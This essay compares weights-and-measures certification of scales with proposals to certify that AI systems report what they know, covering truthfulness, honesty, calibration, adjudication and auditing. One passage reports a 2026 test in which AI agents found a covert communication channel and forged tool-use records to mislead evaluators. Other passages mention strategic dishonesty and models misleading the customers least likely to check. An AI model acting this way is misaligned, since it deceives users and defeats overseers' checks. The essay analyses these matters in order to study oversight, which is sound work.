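# Certifying that AI systems report what they know: lessons from weights and measures

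## How scales and meters are certified, and what an AI system would be certified to do

Legal metrology, commonly known as weights and measures regulation, is the legal control of measurements and measuring instruments. It covers shop scales, fuel pumps, taximeters and household gas and electricity meters, but legislators also include instruments that have little to do with trade, such as police breath testers and speed meters. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) is an intergovernmental body that drafts model regulations for its member states. Almost every country has weights and measures law because manufacturers and sellers run the measuring and buyers seldom know how it works, which puts buyers at a disadvantage, according to OIML's *National metrology systems* (2020). The law compensates for this with checks that do not depend on the seller's word.

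People who question an AI system are often in the buyer's position. A large language model, a program trained on text to answer in ordinary language, may hold information that the person asking lacks and cannot check, and the company that runs it may profit more from one answer than from another. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that sells products by choosing the statements most likely to lead to a sale. Could an inspector certify that such a system reports what it knows, as an inspector certifies a scale, so that the customer need not trust the company? The answer depends first on what a scale's certificate covers, which is less than many shoppers suppose, and then on what an AI system would be certified to do.

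### What the scale measures, and against what

*Legal Metrology* (2025), an explainer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an electronic counter scale produces its reading in stages. The goods press on a load cell, a sensor that turns force into a small voltage, and a converter turns the voltage into a number. Software then applies the calibration parameters, which fix how many kilograms correspond to a given signal. In the explainer's example, 1.75 millivolts corresponds to 2.50 kilograms. The software may also subtract the weight of the container and calculate the price, and the result appears on a display or a receipt. Legal control covers each stage and ends at the first final display, the figure both parties can rely on in a dispute. NIST calls the sequence a chain of trust because even a perfect load cell gives no protection if the shopkeeper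 can alter the calibration parameters.

Annex I of the European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the Measuring Instruments Directive, defines the terms that inspectors use. The directive covers automatic weighing instruments but not ordinary counter scales, though its terms fit both. The measurand is the quantity being measured, which for a scale is the mass of the goods on the pan. An influence quantity is anything else that affects the reading, such as temperature, humidity, vibration, a dip in the mains voltage or a nearby radio transmitter. The manufacturer must state the conditions in which the instrument will work. Under those conditions, its error may not exceed the maximum permissible error, which is the largest deviation from the true value that the law allows. Unless a specific rule provides otherwise, this limit applies to readings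 both above and below the true value.

Besides staying within the limit, an instrument must give nearly the same reading when the same load is weighed again under the same conditions, and when another person weighs it in another place. It must also keep its characteristics for a period the manufacturer estimates, provided the owner looks after it.

An instrument's error is the difference between its reading and the true value. Nobody can look up the true mass of a bag of rice, so inspectors check instruments against a reference standard, an object or procedure of known value. For a shop scale, the standard is a set of metal weights. The inspector puts a five-kilogram weight on the pan and sees how far the display is from five kilograms. The weight can be trusted only because a laboratory has compared it with a more accurate weight, which another laboratory has compared with a still more accurate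 one, and so on up to the national standard of mass that NIST keeps. Traceability means that this chain has no gaps and that the uncertainty of each comparison is documented.

In *Specifications, Tolerances, and Other Technical Requirements for Weighing and Measuring Devices*, Baucom, Benham and colleagues (2025) ask that the combined error and uncertainty of an inspector's weights, when used without correction, be less than one third of the error the law allows in the device being tested. With less accurate weights, an inspector could fail a good scale or pass a bad one.

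Most US weights and measures work is based on NIST Handbook 44 (2026 edition), a model code that has force only where a state adopts it. Its stated purpose is to remove from use devices that give false readings, are faulty in construction, or make fraud easier. A device is faulty in construction if it does not hold its adjustment or repeat its readings. The code sets error limits to deal with false readings, and a separate design requirement to prevent fraud, which also covers software and anything attached to the device.

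### The legal life of one scale

In an American state that applies every step, certification of a grocer's counter scale begins with type approval, before that scale is built. Type approval is a decision that a design meets the legal requirements, based on tests of one or a few samples. The manufacturer sends samples to the National Type Evaluation Program of the National Council on Weights and Measures, the body in which officials and industry representatives work out the text of Handbook 44. Laboratory specialists can study the design in depth, expose the scale to heat and radio interference, and check whether every function that affects the reading is secure once the seals are on, none of which can be done on a shop counter. If the design passes, the certificate describes those functions and the method of sealing.

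Type approval cannot establish the condition of the particular scale that the grocer will buy. NIST states explicitly that approving a design does not guarantee each unit. The samples tested may also be unrepresentative, because the manufacturer supplies them. OIML's *Principles of assurance of metrological control* (2011) describes an incentive to submit "gold-plated" instruments, which the manufacturer has already tested at length. If this practice became common, the approved samples would bear little relation to the instruments on sale.

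Initial verification, the first check that an individual instrument complies, closes part of that gap. OIML's *Initial and subsequent verification of measuring instruments and processes* (1988) describes the inspector's work. The inspector confirms that the scale matches the approved design and, if it is already in the shop, checks whether it is level, whether its surroundings suit it, and whether the customer can read the display. The inspector then tests the scale with reference weights at several points across its range and runs smaller tests, such as checking whether the reading depends on whether the load has been rising or falling. Finally, the inspector records the errors and accepts or rejects the scale.

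A scale must do more than pass the weights test to be approved. Baucom and colleagues distinguish accurate devices from correct ones. A device is accurate when its readings stay within the limits, and correct when it also meets every applicable design requirement. A scale might weigh to the gram but have an adjustment that anyone could reach without breaking a seal. That scale would be accurate but not correct, and the official should not approve it.

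An inspector in a shop has no climate chamber or radio laboratory, and the consequences can be large. OIML reported in 2011 on an investigation of more than 300 weighbridges, the platform scales used to weigh lorries. Investigators held ordinary half-watt walkie-talkies near them, and 29 per cent of the weighbridges were sensitive to the signal, mostly at half a metre or less. In some cases the indicated mass shifted by one or two tonnes and stayed steady at the wrong figure. OIML noted that inspectors had no agreed method for testing this on site. In the United States, the National Council addresses part of this problem by auditing tests that manufacturers of certain classes of weighing equipment run on random samples from their own production.

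Once the scale has passed, the official seals it. An approval seal, usually a conspicuous sticker, shows the public that an official has examined the scale. A security seal closes off the adjustments so that nobody can change them without breaking it. On electronic devices, a log of changes can do the same job, and Handbook 44 treats an update to the software that determines the reading as one of these changes. Metrologists use the term "tamper evidence" for a seal, log or software identifier that shows that someone has altered an instrument but does not necessarily prevent it. A broken wire seal shows that someone may have opened the scale, but not who, or whether the readings got worse. An intact seal does not reveal wear in a load cell that nobody has touched.

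Sealing has become harder as the reading moves away from the instrument. Among other changes to the Measuring Instruments Directive, *Directive (EU) 2026/706 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) allows gas and electricity meters to show their result on a remote display, and electric vehicle chargers and compressed gas dispensers to show it on the customer's own device. The result must be traceable to the instrument under control, and security measures must provide evidence of any tampering. "Traceable" here means that one can follow the displayed figure back to the instrument that produced it, which differs from its meaning for weights. Member states must apply the new rules from 10 October 2028. According to the amendment's preamble, the technical requirements had not changed for more than twenty years.

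The grocer's scale drifts once it is in use. Reverification is a later check, made at set intervals or after repair. It relies more on the overall error than the first check did and omits most tests of characteristics that cannot change with use. According to NIST, an inspector may assume that a type-approved scale is still secure if the scale, its software version and its sealing match the certificate, the seals are intact, and there are no physical signs of manipulation. The inspector must still test accuracy and watch how the staff use the scale. These checks describe the scale only on the day of the visit. According to OIML, a field official's responsibility never extends past the moment of observation, and the maker or owner remains primarily responsible throughout.

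In-service surveillance means that officials check instruments in use between verifications. It also covers how people use them, because an accurate scale does a customer little good if the shop assistant forgets to subtract the weight of the packaging. A 1988 OIML document therefore distinguishes testing the instrument from testing the whole measuring process. To test the process, the inspector should keep conditions as they are in daily trade, which may mean posing as a customer and letting the regular staff do the weighing. The document also provides for "double-blind" test objects, whose true value the inspector knows and which the staff do not realise are a test. The weakness of surveillance is its limited coverage, because each test purchase examines only one of the thousands of transactions a shop makes.

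When a scale fails a check, the official rejects it and orders its correction. Baucom and colleagues advise taking a device out of use at once if its error could cause serious economic injury to either party, but a device with a minor fault may stay in service for a reasonable time until it is repaired. Officials should leave repairs to commercial firms where they can, because an inspector who repairs scales gains an interest in the result. The repairer should bring the error as close to zero as practicable, not just within the limit. The official then retests the scale to the narrower limits that apply to new equipment, and it returns to use if it passes. A scale that cannot be repaired is permanently removed from trade.

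Even this last step can miss errors, because a repairer who adjusts a scale before measuring its error destroys the evidence of how wrong it was. OIML complains that authorities lose much of their data this way wherever the law does not require repairers to test first and report the results.

### Error and fraud

The first of six principles that OIML set out in 2011 is that the right system of control depends on its aim, so a system meant to eliminate fraud must differ from one meant to ensure correct measurement. OIML states this principle without arguing for it, but the cases later in the same document provide an argument.

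A worn load cell gives the same wrong reading whether or not an inspector is in the shop. For a long time, much the same was true of the common frauds. A trader who moved a mechanical scale out of adjustment left it that way, so reverification found the fault, and the practice more or less died out once inspectors could seal the mechanism. Electronics made it possible to hide a fraud during an inspection. OIML describes a device, nicknamed the "turbo", that adds pulses to the sensor's signal so that the meter registers more than it delivers. Investigators found examples in Czech taximeters and Spanish fuel pumps. The owner can switch the device on and off remotely, so the pump is accurate while the inspector is there. OIML considers reverification nearly powerless against such a device. An unannounced purchase by an inspector posing as a customer works better. OIML also became wary of letting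 repair firms carry out reverification, since nobody can fit a turbo without a repairer's help.

Even without a hidden device, an owner can have every pump in a filling station set slightly in the station's favour, because modern instruments are stable enough to keep each error inside the legal limit. Each pump passes its test, and the customers as a group pay for fuel they never receive. OIML calls this "soft fraud" and notes that it is legal under many metrology laws. To forbid it, legislators need a rule about the pattern of errors rather than their size. Under Handbook 44, equipment at a single place of business counts as badly maintained if its errors predominantly favour the business. The European Union's 2026 amendment has a similar rule for devices that convert gas readings, which may neither exploit the permissible error nor systematically favour any party.

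A fraudulent instrument can thus pass an accuracy test in at least two ways, neither of which is specific to scales. It can behave differently when tested, or its errors can be small but all in the same direction.

### Truthfulness, honesty and faithful reporting

To certify an AI system in this manner, one needs to settle what the system is supposed to get right. Everyday speech runs several things together, and Evans and colleagues did much to separate them. Truthfulness is saying only what is true, whatever the speaker believes. Honesty is saying only what one believes, whether or not it is true. They put both in the form of implications that hold for every statement S:

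- truthful: if the system states S, then S is true;
- honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S;
- undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. An honest system can still say false things if its beliefs are wrong, and a speaker who says something true while believing it false is truthful but not honest. An examiner checks truthfulness by comparing a statement with the facts, and honesty by comparing it with what the model believes. In the terms used for scales, the reference for honesty is inside the instrument being tested.

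Evans and colleagues would say that an AI system holds a belief if that belief predicts the system's behaviour where it acts competently and corresponds naturally to the computations behind that behaviour. In 2021 they doubted that the models of the day had beliefs in this sense. The practical way to find out what a model believes is belief elicitation, which means questioning it without pressure or incentive. Researchers disagree about how reliable the results are.

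A system that never says anything satisfies both definitions, as Evans and colleagues point out, but a customer wants more than the absence of false statements. Faithful reporting adds two requirements to honesty. The speaker must state its real degree of confidence and must not withhold what was asked for. This resembles what Evans and colleagues call broad truthfulness, under which a system also avoids misleading people with true statements, is clear and informative, and is open about the limits of its knowledge. They wanted AI systems to have these qualities but thought broad truthfulness was too vague to serve as a standard. They proposed a narrower standard, that a system should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Faithful reporting is partly open to the same objection, because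 somebody has to decide what counts as withholding.

### A question about a kettle

Suppose a retailer uses a language model on its website to sell an electric kettle. The manufacturer has issued a notice that the switch in some units fails to cut the power when the water boils. A customer asks the model whether the kettle has any known defects.

In the mildest case, the notice came out yesterday and has not reached the model, so the model answers that there are no notices. The answer is false, but the model takes it to be true. The model has made an honest error, which fails on truthfulness but passes on honesty, and also on faithful reporting if the model was as sure as it sounded. Evans and colleagues would also ask whether a present-day system with the same information should have known better. If the model could have searched the manufacturer's website and did not, the falsehood may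 well be negligent.

The case changes if the notice is among the documents that the retailer has given the model. Suppose the model describes the switch's fault correctly to an engineer who isn't buying anything, but tells the customer that there are no known defects. This is a lie by the usual definition, a false statement that the speaker does not believe. Evans and colleagues define a lie by an AI as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no regard for its truth, so nobody has to prove what the model believed. If training has pushed the model towards saying whatever sells kettles, the denial is a lie under their definition even if nothing inside the model counts as a belief. But a certificate of honesty concerns what the model believes, so the usual definition is the one that fits.

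To make the sale more subtly, the model might reply that every kettle of this type passed a safety test before leaving the factory. Even if that is true and the model believes it, the customer will wrongly conclude that the kettle has no known fault. The reply is then truthful and honest, but it isn't faithful reporting, because the customer asked about known defects and was given a different fact that sounds like an answer.

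Or the model might answer only in part, saying that the kettle's lid tends to stick but leaving out the dangerous fault. The answer is true and relevant, but the omission again shows up only under faithful reporting. A model that openly declines to discuss defects is a harder case. The narrow standard of Evans and colleagues almost always leaves a system free to stay silent. An open refusal withholds what the customer asked for, but it at least shows the customer that the question remains unanswered. Some refusals are also proper, such as refusing to give one customer another's home address, so a certificate would have to list the refusals it permits.

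In the last case, the notice covers only kettles from one month's production, and the model cannot tell which month the retailer's stock comes from. It puts the chance that this kettle is unaffected at 60 per cent, but tells the customer without qualification that it is unaffected. That statement may turn out to be true, but it misreports the model's confidence.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) treats overstated confidence as a general fault of language models. A model might answer fifty questions with an internal confidence of 70 per cent and get exactly thirty-five right, which would make its confidence perfectly calibrated in the statistical sense. But if it gives all fifty answers in the same assured tone, a reader cannot tell that fifteen are wrong, or that these fifty deserve less trust than answers the model was nearly certain of. The paper contrasts this with a model whose wording follows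 its confidence. That model asserts answers plainly above 90 per cent, qualifies them between 60 and 80, and openly admits uncertainty below 60. Both models would have the same accuracy score.

Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is different from faithful reporting of confidence, though the two are easy to confuse. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sets a calibration target for each question. A model can give many different responses to a question *q*, each with some probability, and its expected accuracy on *q* is the total probability of the correct ones. The confidence it reports should equal that number, so that a report of 80 per cent goes with an 80 per cent chance of being right. The paper calls this aim honesty alignment, but in the terms defined above it is closer to truthfulness, because it compares the model's confidence with correct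 answers rather than with the model's own view. A model that is sincerely 95 per cent sure, but right only 60 per cent of the time, is badly calibrated even though it reports faithfully when it says 95 per cent.

If the retailer in the example of the honest error had deliberately kept the notice from the model, the model would still give the same answer just as honestly. It would pass any test that compares its statements with its beliefs, but the customer would buy a dangerous kettle from a seller who knew about the danger. Evans and colleagues foresaw that a developer could deliberately induce a false belief and deploy the system where that belief would most mislead users. They saw that this could also happen unintentionally. If training rewards a model both for honesty and for some convenient falsehood, the easiest way to satisfy both is to believe the falsehood. Partly for this reason,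 they thought that enforcing honesty alone would be insufficient. OIML's first principle for scales leads to the same conclusion. Certifying that a model reports its beliefs faithfully would not by itself guard against fraud by the people who supply those beliefs.

Two layers of an AI product matter for comparing it with the scale. A developer trains the model and fixes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A company such as the retailer then deploys the model with its own instructions, documents and tools. The table gives the nearest AI counterpart to each step in the life of the scale.

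| Step for the scale | Nearest counterpart for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Type approval: laboratory tests on samples of a design | Evaluation of a model version before release |
| Initial verification: reference weights on each new scale | Test questions put to each deployment, with the deployer's instructions, documents and tools in place |
| Sealing: a seal or log that shows alterations | A digital fingerprint of the weights, and a log of changes to instructions and tools |
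| Reverification: a repeat check at intervals or after repair | A repeat evaluation at intervals or after an update |
| In-service surveillance: official checks in the shop, some by inspectors posing as customers | Review of real conversations, and test questions from examiners posing as users |
| Rejection, repair and retest | Withdrawal from service, retraining or correction, and a new evaluation |

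## The case for and against certifying a model's reports

In 2021, when GPT-3 was a leading language model, Evans and colleagues published the fullest proposal for a regime like the one in the table. They expected GPT-3's successors to speak for companies in millions of personalised conversations, and proposed two kinds of institution to keep those conversations truthful. Certifiers would examine systems before release and certify only those that met a standard, and adjudicators would rule on challenged statements after release.

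Certification and adjudication each make up for a weakness in the other. A certifier has to invent its test questions, and a system might answer them truthfully yet lie to customers who ask differently. An adjudicator works from real conversations, but hears only about the statements that people report. To address these weaknesses, they suggested searching a system's first few hundred conversations after release for falsehoods, if the users consented. Other organisations could act like consumer protection bodies, trying to get released systems to say false things and publishing the results.

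### How an adjudicator would find negligence

Laws against lying often require proof of intent to deceive or of harm. Evans and colleagues wanted a standard that required neither. Intent is hard to establish in a machine, and tracing harm is expensive and misses people who never learn that they were deceived. Their standard, avoiding negligent falsehoods, depends only on the statement and on what an AI system could feasibly have recognised at the time.

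In the kettle example, the retailer's model told a customer that the kettle has no known defects. The adjudicator first determines what the model claimed. A long answer may contain several claims, each needing its own verdict, and each reading of an ambiguous claim is weighted by how likely a listener was to take it that way. Evaluators then investigate the facts, including any that came out after the conversation, and give the claim an accuracy score between 0 and 1. After reading the manufacturer's safety notice, they might give this claim 0.05.

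A low score shows only that the statement was probably false. To decide whether it was negligent, the adjudicator compares the model with other AI systems, most simply by putting similar systems in the same position and seeing what they answer. The paper's example is a sales system that claims its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB band. The claim was negligent if nearly all other sales systems would describe the same hats more accurately or admit that they don't know. The method doesn't work where one system dominates a market, or where every system in a trade has the same reason to exaggerate.

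For those cases the proposal has a second method, a benchmark made up of AI systems trained to predict the evaluators' scores. These systems have limited computing resources, so that they represent what a contemporary system could reasonably manage. A claim is a negligent falsehood if the evaluators' score and the benchmark's score both fall below a set threshold, say 0.3. If the safety notice was among the model's documents, the benchmark might score the denial at 0.1, and the retailer's model would fail. If the manufacturer had published the notice only a minute before the denial, a benchmark with the same information as the model might score the denial at 0.9, and the model would pass.

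The verdict does not depend on how capable the retailer's own model is. If it did, companies could escape an adverse verdict by deploying weak systems, or systems that only seemed weak. The standard would also rise without new legislation, because newer benchmark systems recognise more falsehoods. A scale's maximum permissible error, by contrast, changes only when someone amends the regulation.

To certify a whole system, an examiner has to add up many such scores, and a plain average would let several small inaccuracies count as much as one outright lie. One remedy in the paper is to score the falsity of each claim as (1 − accuracy)^a, where a larger *a* gives more weight to the worst claims. Four claims with an accuracy of 0.75 together count as much as one claim with an accuracy of 0 when *a* = 1, but only a sixty-fourth as much when *a* = 4.

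### Why truthfulness and not honesty

One reason not to rely on an honesty test, noted earlier, is that it rewards a model that comes to believe convenient falsehoods. Evans and colleagues add that a developer who wanted to lie undetected could build a system that nobody can interpret, so that no examiner could tell what it believed. A large system may also consist of many models that pass information to one another. When a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something other staff know is false, people may fairly say that the company has lied, even though the spokesperson has not. Similarly, an honesty test might find no single model that lied, whereas a truthfulness standard could hold the developer responsible for the system as a whole.

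The standard also covers the retailer who withholds the safety notice from the model. If an owner should reasonably have given the system information but didn't, the owner is plausibly as responsible for the resulting false statement as if the system had made it knowingly.

Honesty has remained hard to test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls it "operationally undefined" wherever researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true, and *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) still describes systematic honesty testing as underdeveloped. But the errors have changed since 2021. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the leading models hallucinate, or present inventions as fact, less often, while researchers have documented distinct incidents of strategic dishonesty. If accidental errors keep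 falling, the model may have had the right answer in a growing share of the remaining cases. A count of false statements doesn't separate these cases from accidental errors. Evans and colleagues wanted certifiers to use honesty tests as a supplement, because a system whose statements always match its beliefs is unlikely to choose its rare falsehoods for their effect.

### Support from metrologists, markets and medicine

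Metrologists have taken up the question because AI is entering the instruments they already control. In *Metrological AI Reliability Verification*, Zeuner and Couvreur (2025) set out a scheme from METAS, the Swiss Federal Institute of Metrology. They argue that an AI's behaviour can change soon after commissioning, so buyers can't assume, as they usually do with products, that it will keep the properties its maker warranted. They therefore want it verified before use and again at intervals, to catch the equivalent of drift in an instrument. The examiner would check the operating environment, the AI's behaviour and the competence of its user, who would hold something like a driving licence. Repeating these three checks in each of five phases, from design to disposal, gives fifteen testing steps, and an accredited body could certify the result.

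The scheme was still under development in September 2025, and in one respect it is weaker than the control of scales. Zeuner and Couvreur would let the sponsor of the test supply its own list of requirements, because official standards take longer to write than software takes to change. Manufacturers could also choose how to interpret properties such as transparency and fairness. A grocer does not set the error limits for the shop's scale, and a certificate is less useful to a buyer if the seller helped decide what it certifies.

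Supporters of certification consider an AI that works as a measuring instrument the ideal first case, because it is a small test object with a narrow purpose. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes one such instrument, a thermocouple from the UK's National Physical Laboratory. A thermocouple measures temperature through a voltage, and its readings drift after exposure to great heat. This one contains a small metal ingot. A machine-learning model detects when the ingot begins to melt, and the device is recalibrated using the metal's known melting temperature. The model's report therefore has a reference standard inside the instrument, which the questions people ask a chatbot seldom have. Adel and colleagues also insist that a measurement reported without its uncertainty is incomplete. By that rule, a report of "no known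 defects" with no stated uncertainty would be incomplete even if it were true.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) makes a separate, economic case for certification. It argues that buyers can't tell good AI products from bad ones described in the same words, so they discount every seller's claims and careful developers get no reward for their care. Economists call this a market for lemons. Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve the problem, because a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives competitors and potential litigants material to use against it. A survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners found that 73 per cent expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Papakonstantinou and colleagues conclude that independent bodies should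 certify deployed systems by their results. Their certificate would cover much more than truthful reporting, including evidence that a system benefits the people it affects, so their argument only partly supports a certificate of faithful reporting.

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that a certifier need not understand how a model works, since societies have long authorised experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A hospital that lets a surgeon operate relies on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability for malpractice and the power to withdraw the licence. They want AI deployments to meet six similar conditions: a defined domain, independent checks, monitoring, a responsible party, a way for affected people to contest decisions, and a procedure for withdrawal. A zero on any required condition blocks authorisation, however well the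 deployment does on the others.

The analogy is weaker on sanctions. Surgeons avoid malpractice partly because they fear losing their livelihood, but Evans and colleagues note that an AI system need not care about its reputation. Penalties would have to fall on the company, which is one reason some people would audit the developer rather than the model's statements. The regulation of medical devices also falls short of the ideal in practice. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, of which only 62 had documents containing a prospective study of how the device performs once on the market.

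### Truth or credibility

A certifier can check a system's statements only against its own findings, not against the truth itself. A system that passes has therefore shown that it is credible, in the sense that it rarely says things the examiners would judge badly false. Credibility coincides with truthfulness when the examiners are right, but when they are wrong, a developer who trains for the certificate will train the system to repeat their error.

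An inspector of scales can't observe true mass directly either, but knows roughly how wrong the reference weights could be because they are traceable to a standard. A panel of experts on minimum wages has no comparable way to estimate how wrong its own judgment could be.

Evans and colleagues concede most of this. Their formal standard concerns "suspected" falsehoods, and they accept that any mechanism for judging truth will make errors. They would have evaluators mark many verdicts as provisional and keep reviewing them. On questions that evaluators cannot settle, only overconfident statements would count as negligent. They also point out that an unbiased investigator can answer many useful questions, such as whether an insurance policy covers a treatment. The objection still applies to the name, because a customer will probably trust a system certified as truthful more than one certified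 as credible, though both labels would rest on the same test.

That extra trust matters because a rule against false statements doesn't remove the motive to mislead. If training rewards a model for selling kettles and the rule prevents plain falsehoods, further training will favour other ways to mislead, such as selective emphasis, well-chosen anecdotes and true statements that lead customers to the wrong conclusion. Customers would then be less suspicious when the deception was harder to see. The filling stations that set every pump slightly in their own favour exploited a similar gap in the rules.

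The proposal's answer is to ask a system about its own earlier statements, which Evans and colleagues call truthfulness amplification. A customer might ask, "Would independent auditors judge that you misled me in the last three minutes?" If the auditors have a public record of past rulings, one answer is true and the other is a negligent falsehood, so the narrow standard helps to expose deception that it does not directly forbid. But customers have to think of asking, and a model that knows its customers well may be able to predict which of them won't ask and mislead only those. Certifiers could ask such questions routinely, and the paper suggests requiring that a system never lie to cover an earlier mistake. That requirement may be more realistic than perfect accuracy, and it is closer to what most customers mean by honesty.

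Critics also object that the proposal would scale penalties to the severity of the falsehood, not to the harm it did or the profit it brought. A fine of £10,000 would discourage a lie about a kettle but not one that helps to sell a £5 million machine, and a fine large enough for the machine would make most small uses of AI too expensive to continue. Losing the certificate would cost a company more if it had more business to lose, and Evans and colleagues leave room for later standards to consider harm and motive. But requiring adjudicators to measure harm would remove much of the simplicity that made the standard attractive.

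### When the system knows more than its examiner

Evans and colleagues themselves raised the further problem of claims that evaluators cannot check. If evaluators penalise such a claim, users lose the benefit of the system's better understanding, but if they accept it, the system can lie freely on that subject. In 2021 this was a problem for the future, because a group of human experts could still outperform AI on almost any question, which is no longer true.

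An investigation in 2026 suggests how hard it would be to examine a model's honesty. *Certified Uncertain*, Depp's essay for the Committee for Justice, draws on an independent report about a cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran in July with tens of thousands of AI agents. About 1,200 of the agents found an unintended way to communicate, and some looked into altering the evidence that evaluators would inspect. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI systems, reviewed about 1,300 long transcripts and found successfully forged records of tool use in about 7 per cent of them. They had no direct access to the main model, and they had so much material that they relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse it, which were sometimes unreliable. After six days on site, their conclusions were still preliminary. The test concerned hacking, but an examiner of honesty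 would face the same volume of material and need the same kind of help.

One answer from supporters of certification is to change what the examiner checks. The examiner could verify that the developer used a training method known to produce truthful systems, or use trusted AI systems to judge untrusted ones. Both options depend on research that was unfinished in 2021. The simplest hope is that a model trained to be truthful on questions people can check will stay truthful on the rest, but the paper describes this as very uncertain.

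The other answer is that checking often takes less knowledge than discovering. Konrad and colleagues distinguish formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs line by line, from empirical ones, such as clinical trials and crash statistics, and institutional ones, such as appeals. A proof checker doesn't need to know how anyone found the proof, and a forecaster's record can be checked once the events have happened. The objection is therefore strongest where no formal check exists and the outcome comes late or never, as with much legal, financial and strategic advice. Where no verifier is plausible, Konrad and colleagues would refuse to authorise autonomous decisions but would still let the system advise a named, accountable person. For a certificate of faithful reporting, this concedes the objection, because a person who relies on advice that nobody can check is in the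 same position as a shopper relying on an unverified scale.

### A product without a list of uses

A scale only measures weight, and its load cell responds smoothly, so an inspector who tests it at several loads can reasonably assume that it behaves similarly at the loads in between. Nobody knows how to arrange the questions people ask a language model so that good answers to two guarantee a good answer to a third. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct solution on one complex managerial task. Depp concludes that no finite set of tests can show how a model will behave with every prompt, user, tool and update. Zeuner and Couvreur, who favour certification, also describe the possible uses as nearly indefinite in number.

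Supporters reply that nobody has to certify the model in general. Konrad and colleagues attach the authorisation to one deployment by one named deployer, so the same model might be authorised to draft letters but forbidden to make diagnoses. They would also measure what share of real questions falls inside the authorised domain. This approach works fairly well for the kettle retailer, whose customers mostly ask about products, deliveries and returns, but much less well for a general assistant, whose domain is whatever people type. It also requires many more certificates, because each retailer's instructions and documents create a separate case.

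Depp accepts that testing is valuable and would borrow a principle from drug manufacturing, where the US regulator holds that makers must build quality into a product and cannot add it by testing the finished one. Manufacturers therefore monitor the production process continuously. Depp's approach is technically similar to the METAS scheme, which also follows a system through its whole life, but differs on legal power. Depp opposes giving any official the authority to block a release, because large companies can afford the cost of compliance and small ones often cannot, and because a company may use the certificate as a defence against lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred patients' state-law claims about its approved design and labelling.

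A legislature could prevent that last effect by declaring that a certificate is no defence in court, and Depp recommends something similar for federal evaluations. The cost to small companies is harder to avoid. Papakonstantinou and colleagues favour a voluntary certificate with several tiers, the lowest of which would rely on evidence that many responsible organisations already produce. But they also hope it will develop as SOC 2 did, a voluntary audit of data security that became effectively compulsory once large customers demanded it from their suppliers. Customers' purchasing rules could then shut out small developers just as a legal requirement would.

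### Who decides what is true

Governments have more to gain by controlling what AI systems may say about an election, a war or an epidemic than by misstating the kilogram. Evans and colleagues themselves compare the worst outcome to the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In their scenario, a faction could appoint sympathetic judges to the adjudicating body, and those judges would make partisan rulings. Later judges would follow these as precedents, or rely on AI systems that the earlier rulings approved, so the errors would persist long after the faction had gone. The controls might also spread to people, for instance if society came to expect everyone to have an AI assistant vouch for what they say.

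They propose several safeguards. A system could state almost any view, even that the Earth is flat, provided it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. Adjudicators would base their rulings on evidence rather than precedent. Several evaluating bodies could share power, or many contributors could share it, as they do on Wikipedia.

The first safeguard is weaker than it looks, because people also disagree about which claims are controversial. Whoever decides when a system must add a caveat keeps much of the power that the caveat was meant to remove. Capture can also happen without anyone planning it. If 95 per cent of customers are attached to a false belief, a developer has a commercial reason to let its system agree with them, and evaluators who depend on public support have a similar reason to let the system pass.

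Several bodies are safer than one if most would normally fall under somebody's influence, because each additional body adds a chance that at least one stays honest. If most would normally stay independent, an additional body mainly adds a chance that something goes wrong. In an online discussion of the proposal by Evans and colleagues, one participant suggested making the standards optional and letting users choose among competing evaluators. Another feared that each political camp would then have its own certified version of the facts.

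Supporters have a better answer, which is to limit certificates to subjects that rarely divide political parties, such as product recalls, insurance cover and delivery dates. These certificates would still protect many buyers. Evans and colleagues add that some rules about false statements by AI will develop regardless, so declining to design them leaves that work to others. This is a reason to think about standards early, but it does not show that an official standard would do more good than harm.

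The danger of capture also comes largely from certifying truthfulness rather than honesty. An examiner of honesty has to decide only whether the model told the customer what it believed, not whether, for example, a minimum wage destroys jobs. A certificate of honesty would therefore need no official arbiter for most disputed questions, and it could apply even where the system knows more than its examiner. But the examiner would need a reliable way to find out what the model believes, which Evans and colleagues were trying to avoid.

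### The facts in dispute

Part of this quarrel is about values, such as whether the state should license speech by machines at all, and no experiment will settle it. On other points the two sides make different assumptions about facts:

- whether an examiner can establish what a model believes, as distinct from what it says;
- whether a model that reports faithfully under examination does so with customers;
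- how quickly a deployed system changes, and so how soon a certificate goes out of date;
- whether a customer or inspector can tell that the system in use is the one that passed;
- whether a feasible number of test questions can support a stated error rate across an open-ended range of uses;
- whether inspectors can stay independent of the companies they examine and the governments that appoint them.

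## The case for auditing the developer instead

Supporters and critics of certification mostly argue about the AI system itself. Others think an auditor should examine the company that builds it, including its internal controls, records and public claims. The leading models change every few months and answer questions on almost any subject, so a certificate for one version is a poor guide to the next. A company's procedures change more slowly, and an auditor can read them, interview the staff who follow them and check whether the company keeps its promises.

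*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for this approach. Auditors would verify leading developers' claims about safety and security, and judge their systems and practices against the relevant standards. Financial auditors already examine companies' books and publish a conclusion that investors can use without seeing the books. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI because they doubt that publishing everything would work, since many details are confidential for good reasons and outsiders would need expert help to interpret them.

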